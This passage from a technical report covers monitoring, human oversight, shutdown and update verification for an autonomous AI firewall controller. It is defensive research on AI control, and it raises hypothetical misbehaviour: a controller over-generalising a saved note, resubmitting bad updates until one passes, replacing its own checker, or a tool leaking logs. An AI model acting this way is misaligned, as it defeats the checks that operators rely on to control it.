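Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, tested this in the CAGE 2 simulator against two scripted attackers. Meander takes over one subnet at a time, while B_line heads straight for the operational server. They ran a trained defender against each attacker for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, which produced a million records per attacker of which state s′ followed each state s and action a.

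During operation, the monitor looks up the latest s and a in these records. It flags the step if s′ is not among the recorded results or if its estimated probability is not above a threshold ρ. The researchers used a type of neural network for this, but when ρ is zero, the monitor flags any transition that never occurred in the training data.

They first measured how often the monitor flagged attackers it had already seen:

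| Threshold ρ | Episodes flagged, Meander | Episodes flagged, B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 782 of 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The researchers kept ρ at zero because even the smallest increase they tried made the monitor flag most episodes. If each step took a minute, 15 flagged episodes in 1,000 would mean a false alarm about every four and a half days, a rate a small team could handle.

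Samaddar and colleagues then had the attacker switch from Meander to B_line at a random step. They report that the monitor flagged the switch at the next step. The system then restored the affected machine to a safe state and changed to the policy trained against B_line, and each episode had at most two flagged steps. Without the restoration, the network kept moving into unseen states even after the policy changed. When the researchers removed everything the system had learned about B_line, the monitor still detected the switch promptly but flagged many more steps.

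They don't give an overall detection rate. Some episodes with a switch had no flagged steps, so the monitor may have missed some switches.

The method may be hard to use on a real network. CAGE 2's observations are very simple, and only a small share of the possible states occur. Real telemetry rarely repeats exactly, so a monitor that looked for exact matches would flag almost everything, and a company would have to group similar states. Unfamiliar situations, such as the first day of a new payroll program, are also often harmless, and a familiar attack can still do damage.

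The researchers wanted the controller to hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, but in their experiments the system restored machines automatically. On a real network, restoring a machine would interrupt somebody's work, so a company might prefer to call a person.

### Delay and false alarms

If a controller makes 60 changes an hour and somebody notices a faulty change after ten minutes, the controller has made ten more. Some of them may depend on the faulty one, which makes it harder to undo.

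A monitor can raise the alarm sooner by requiring less evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose a monitor counts the connections that the firewall refuses each minute. The count is abnormal 5% of the time when the controller is healthy and 90% of the time when it is faulty, and each reading is independent. The company can choose how many abnormal readings in a row should trigger an alarm:

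| Readings required | False alarms | Average delay | Changes made in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 a day | 1.1 minutes | 1 |
| 2 | 3.4 a day | 2.3 minutes | 2 |
| 3 | One every 6 days | 3.7 minutes | 4 |
| 5 | One every 6 years | 6.9 minutes | 7 |

Requiring three abnormal readings in a row looks like a good compromise here, but real readings aren't independent. A busy Monday morning might make the count abnormal for an hour, and requiring five in a row wouldn't prevent that false alarm. Faults are also rare, so most alarms may be false even with an accurate monitor, as in the earlier base-rate calculation.

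The company could also use different thresholds for different responses. The monitor might pause the controller after one abnormal reading, let it continue if the next is normal, and call an administrator after three abnormal readings. With a healthy controller, this would cause about 70 short pauses a day but few calls. Slowing the controller down also helps, because at six changes an hour, a ten-minute delay allows only one more change.

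### Watching users and attackers

The company could directly check whether customers can still place orders by running a program outside its network that orders a test product every minute. This would quickly reveal a rule that cuts the web server off from the database, which Invariants A to C don't cover. For testing security measures, the FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* similarly advises choosing an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, and repeating it after each test.

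The controller's effect on attackers is harder to measure, because a lack of alerts can mean either that the controller has stopped them or that nobody has detected them. One partial solution is to have a test machine on the guest Wi-Fi try to connect to the database every minute. Every attempt should fail. A success would reveal a hole in the firewall or a forgotten cable, but the test can find only those that its traffic happens to use.

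The monitors need testing too. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists validating and protecting monitors among ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. The US agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but note that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. The example company could make a forbidden change on a spare firewall each month and measure how long its monitor takes to report it.

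### What people catch and how much they can review

People can catch mistakes that monitors miss because they know things that aren't in the telemetry. An administrator may know that the payroll file is due today, or that nobody approved a reporting program's access to the database. In the Swedish test on 37 machines, people did much better overall than the trained agents, partly because they ignored more of the false alerts.

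People can't review every change that a fast controller makes. If each review takes five minutes, one administrator can handle 12 changes an hour. A controller that makes 60 changes an hour needs five reviewers on duty at all times, or 21 staff working 40-hour weeks. With only one reviewer, 384 changes would be waiting after an eight-hour shift, and clearing them would take another 32 hours.

Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert when almost every request is fine. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 12 an hour sees a harmful one about once every two working weeks.

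Research on browser warnings gives some idea of how people respond to routine requests. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. The gap suggests the design of a warning may matter a great deal, although the two browsers also had different users. Administrators who review firewall changes may be more careful than people browsing the web, so these percentages don't apply to them directly.

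It therefore makes sense to ask for approval less often and to show the reviewer exactly what a change would allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval where mistakes would be serious, such as before an agent deletes critical records. They advise companies to classify actions by likely impact and by how easy they are to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

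Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes three levels of oversight in its interim advice. People can approve actions beforehand, watch and intervene, or leave the agent to work without review. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technical limits and a named person or group responsible for the agent. It also suggests running agents during office hours at first, when more people are available to watch them.

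### When a response can't wait

The main argument against requiring approval is that attackers may finish before anyone gives it. The FBI cites one security firm's finding that in 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they reached. Another firm found that data theft took 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous U.S. incidents in which AI agents increased the speed and scale of attacks.

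The FBI's solution is for people to decide in advance which protections can act automatically, under what conditions, and which decisions must stay with a person. For example, the company might let its controller isolate any single staff laptop for an hour but require approval before it isolates the web server.

Speed matters much more when the controller narrows access than when it widens it, because a delayed block gives an intruder more time, while a delayed permission usually only keeps somebody waiting. The company could therefore let the controller block traffic without approval, as long as Invariants B and C still hold, and require approval before any change that widens access. This would be safer than the 30-minute review rule, which leaves a bad change in place for about as long as an average intruder needs to move to a second machine.

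Government advice is more cautious than this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out control of a company's main firewall. This advice is based on expert judgement rather than measured results. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also wrote in July that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence if organisations begin with lower-risk uses. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC plans to use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

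People must be able to stop a controller, whatever it is allowed to do on its own. Turner reports that the NCSC warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that operators may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the underlying model. The example company should keep the switches for doing this where the controller can't access them, and test them regularly. The controller's latest rules stay on the firewall after it is stopped, so administrators also need an approved rule list ready to load.

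## Keeping guarantees when the controller is updated

Whatever a company proves or measures about its controller describes one version of it. Vendors release new models, engineers retrain policies on recent attacks, and some controllers rewrite their own instructions. Whether a guarantee outlasts an update depends on what the guarantee is about:

| Guarantee | What it depends on | After the weights change |
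|---|---|---|
| Proof that the policy never blocks a trusted partner | The exact weights | Lapses until someone proves it again |
| Clean trials in a digital twin | The whole controller, including its memory | Lapses until the new version passes its own trials |
| Solver check on each rule change | The rule list and the invariants | Survives, because the solver checks whatever the controller proposes |
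| Shield | A model of the network and of both sides' moves | Survives if the model still fits |
| Reference monitor | Its own code and policy | Survives if the controller can't edit or bypass it |

Updating the controller can make a shield's model wrong even if the shield itself is unchanged. Suppose the shield assumes that the attacker gets one move for each of the controller's. If the new version uses a larger model that takes twice as long to decide, the attacker may get two. A new version may also add a tool, and if that tool can reach the firewall without going through the reference monitor, the monitor's guarantees no longer hold.

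### Updates that leave the weights alone

A language-model controller can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the state of such an agent as

A = (Θ, M, T, W)

in which Θ stands for the weights, M for memory, T for tools and skills (procedures the agent has saved), and W for the workflow that decides what happens next. A change to any of the four can change what the agent does.

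Their survey, which draws on 683 papers, warns that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent applies it beyond the cases where it was valid. Suppose a technician tells the example company's controller to ignore refused connections from one staff machine, 10.1.3.8, for the afternoon. The controller saves this as "ignore refused connections from staff machines". A month later, an infected staff laptop starts probing the database, and the controller ignores the refused connections. Nobody attacked the controller, and the original instruction was sensible.

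Successful trials of a controller with an empty memory are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after six months of saving notes. A proof about the weights would in principle be stronger evidence. Memory reaches the model as part of its input, so a proof that holds for every possible input would cover every possible memory. But nobody can yet prove anything that broad about a large language model.

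Deleting a bad note may not undo its effects, because the controller may already have turned it into a saved procedure or passed it to another agent. Chen and colleagues found that research has focused on which memories an agent should store, retrieve or act on. There is little evidence on how to repair the effects of a bad memory, or on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning. A company can at least record where each note came from and which procedures the controller derived from it.

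### Rechecking a network after its weights change

When the weights do change, a verifier can often reuse part of the old proof. The best verifiers use branch and bound, which produces a proof in the form of a tree of splits. The cases at the leaves of the tree together cover every input in the region.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that keeps this tree. When the weights change, IVAN starts by recomputing the bounds for the cases at the tips. In the paper's small example, the original proof took nine bound calculations, four of them inconclusive, so reusing the tree leaves five. IVAN also removes splits that barely tightened the bounds the first time, which reduces the number to three. If the new weights make a case inconclusive, IVAN splits it further, so the result is as reliable as a proof from scratch.

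The researchers tested this on networks whose weights they had rounded to save memory. These are some of the speed-ups compared with starting again:

| Network | Weights rounded to 16 bits | Weights rounded to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9.5× | 3.1× |
| Simple digit classifier | 4.4× | 2.0× |
| Deepest image classifier | 3.2× | 1.3× |
| Widest image classifier | 1.9× | 1.5× |

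Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more, so the old tree fits less well. The largest speedup on a single digit-classifier property was 43×, from 76 seconds to under 2, but properties that were already easy to verify took slightly longer. Retraining a controller on new attacks could well change its weights more than rounding does, which might eliminate the savings. IVAN also works only if the new network has the same structure as the old one, because the tree refers to particular neurons.

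Small enough changes need no new splits at all. For changes confined to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues proved that the old tree still works if the size of the change δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) satisfies

δ ≤ m / (‖c‖ · η)

Here m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, c is the list of coefficients that defines the property, and η is the largest signal that can reach the last layer. With m = 0.3, ‖c‖ = 1 and η = 6, the limit is 0.05.

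Engineers can also plan for updates by proving a property for a range of weights, as *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes. The tiny network from the earlier worked case blocks the partner when ReLU(2a − 1) − 0.5 is above zero. If the weight 2 becomes any w between 1.5 and 3, wa − 1 never exceeds −0.4 while the alert level a is at most 0.2, so the score stays at −0.5 and the network doesn't block the partner. The proof still holds after any retraining that keeps w in this range and changes nothing else.

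But a wide range of w makes the proof harder. For alert levels up to 0.7, the property holds when w = 2, since the score is at most −0.1. It fails when w = 3, so it can't be proved for a range that includes both values.

Some ways of speeding up verification don't work once the controller's weights change. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier has found to be impossible. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast, but the saved combinations can be reused only on the same network, for a narrower question than the one already checked. Retraining may make some of them possible. The method would still help a company find the highest alert level at which one version of its policy never blocks the partner.

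A company needn't redo every proof in its full safety argument when the controller changes, since some are about things other than the network. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which concerns the design of AI hardware and software, gives conditions for keeping old proofs after a change. The record of dependencies must be complete and contain no circular dependencies, and a checker must recheck everything the change affects. In one five-step design, reusing proofs this way cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.5 times as fast. On a company network, the complete record would probably be the hardest condition to meet. For example, if the record omits that a shield depends on the controller's speed, the checker won't recheck the shield when a slower model arrives.

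### A risk budget for all updates

A company mostly has to judge updates to a language-model controller by testing them. Even if each test is strict, the chance of approving at least one bad update grows as more bad updates are tested. If each test independently has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, and the company tests 20 bad updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

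The company can instead cap the total risk over all updates at 5% and give each test a share. One way is to allow the test of update k a risk of

αₖ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²k²)

The shares of even an endless series of updates add up to 5%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Suppose a bad update is one that fails at least 1% of the time. By the clean-trials rule, the company then needs about

n ≈ ln(1/αₖ) / 0.01

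independent trials without a failure:

| Update | Permitted risk | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 350 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 810 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 1,270 |

The number of trials needed per update grows slowly, by about 460 each time k increases tenfold, but a hundred updates still need about 108,000 trials in total. At five minutes each, those trials would keep one digital twin busy for just over a year. That might suit a company that updates its controller every week. A controller that saves ten notes a day would reach its hundredth update in ten days, so a company couldn't test every note this way.

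Rejected updates must count too. Otherwise a controller could resubmit a bad update until it passed by luck.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a general method, SGM, around such a budget. SGM compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh evidence, and installs the new version only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough for that update's share of the risk. They proved that the probability of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement stays below the cap. The proof requires that the system can't alter the test, the test data or the record of how much risk it has used. If somebody changes the test, earlier certificates don't cover the new test.

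In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted a setting in a numerical method over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Accepting any update that looked better in eight quick comparisons led to at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5% of runs. SGM accepted no such updates, but needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test on each update also accepted none, with slightly fewer comparisons than SGM.

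In simulations with artificial updates, the shared budget reduced errors. Only 0.15% to 0.20% of runs accepted an update that brought no improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate 5% tests. Nearly all the difference came from updates that had no effect. SGM also accepted fewer useful updates.

SGM certifies a better average score, which is a poor target for security because an update could stop more attacks on average and still open the database to guests once a month. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. The example company should therefore use its budget to test how often a new version violates Invariants A to C, and treat a better average as a separate requirement.

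A looser approach limits the share of accepted updates that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update at all. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this with a method called TRUST. In its experiments, agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds on reading and programming tasks. When agents kept every revision that scored higher in a small test, 45.59% of the kept revisions brought no real improvement. TRUST reduced this to 2.78% and ended with slightly higher scores. Agents using two versions of SGM's tests barely improved, because those tests accepted almost no revisions.

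TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. With the settings in these experiments, it guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates lower the score by ten percentage points or more. That may be acceptable when a solver must still check every change the controller makes. But a controller that can change the firewall directly could expose the database after a single bad update, so it is better to limit the chance of accepting even one.

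### Machines that prove their own improvements

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a stricter standard, under which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary learning program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its rewards and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The search continues until it finds new code and a proof of this statement:

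switching to the new code now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

The machine then switches to the new code. If it kept its current code, it could continue searching for something better, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. The new code may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

The machine has to forgo every improvement it can't prove. Some proofs may need more time or memory than it has, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that other improvements may have no proof at all. The axioms are an even bigger obstacle for a security controller, because they would have to describe how attackers and customers behave. Current coding agents that edit their own code rely on benchmark scores instead of proofs. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score is a poor match for its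 potential to produce better successors.

A result in logic, Löb's theorem, creates a further difficulty for machines that want to trust their successors. Let S be a consistent set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that

if S proves "if S proves A, then A is true", then S proves A.

So S can confirm that its proof of a statement would be trustworthy only when it can already prove the statement itself.

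Suppose the company's controller and its planned successor both reason in S. The successor will change a firewall rule only after proving that the change keeps guests out of the database. The old controller can show that the successor will always have such a proof. But to conclude that guests will stay out, it also needs the principle that whatever S proves about guests is true, which it can't establish in general. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with pointing out this problem for AI. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they showed that a machine can prove its successor's axioms consistent only if those axioms are weaker than its own. A long line of successors could then prove less and less.

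The obstacle applies to machines that require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that it doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties. SGM also avoids the obstacle because it allows a small risk of error.

A company can also avoid it with a separate checker. Weaver notes that a machine can always obtain the actual proof and check it line by line, without trusting whoever found it. On the example network, a solver can check each rule list the successor proposes, so the old controller never has to establish that the successor's reasoning is sound. Weaver also suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, and the checker is an obvious part to restrict.

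Neural network verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, but they can produce a proof that a small trusted program then checks. These proofs are extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that removes unneeded steps and adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

The checker will eventually need updates too. People have to approve them, because a controller that could replace its checker could also remove the check.

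### New tools under old permissions

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to agents that write their own tools. A person gives the agent a grant listing what it may do. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant, such as writing to one folder or contacting one website. Every built-in operation that accesses files or the network requires the matching token.

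The agent can write a new tool as a short program in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker. Before offering the tool to the agent, L3M makes three checks:

- The program contains no unsafe code and no way to create a token.
- It uses only the kinds of operation it declares.
- The agent's existing tokens cover those operations.

Suppose the company's controller writes a tool that counts failed sign-ins in a log file. The tool declares that it reads files, which the controller may already do, so L3M accepts it. If the tool also tried to send the log to a website without declaring network access, it would fail the second check. If it declared network access but the controller had no network token, L3M wouldn't offer the tool.

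Lean has checked proofs that L3M creates tokens only for permissions in the grant, that no agent can issue a grant to itself, and that every built-in function an accepted program names directly is on the approved list. Eisenach and colleagues don't prove that these properties together make the whole system safe. They rely on the design and on tests to argue that a malicious program can't escape, and they state that nothing proves such a program harmless while L3M is loading it. Checks during the build, not a theorem, prevent programs from forging tokens. The trusted base also includes Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel and the person who writes the grant.

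An L3M agent can also edit its own copy of its standing instructions, so its behaviour may drift while its permissions stay fixed. Even if the company lets the controller edit any firewall rule, a solver still has to check each edit.
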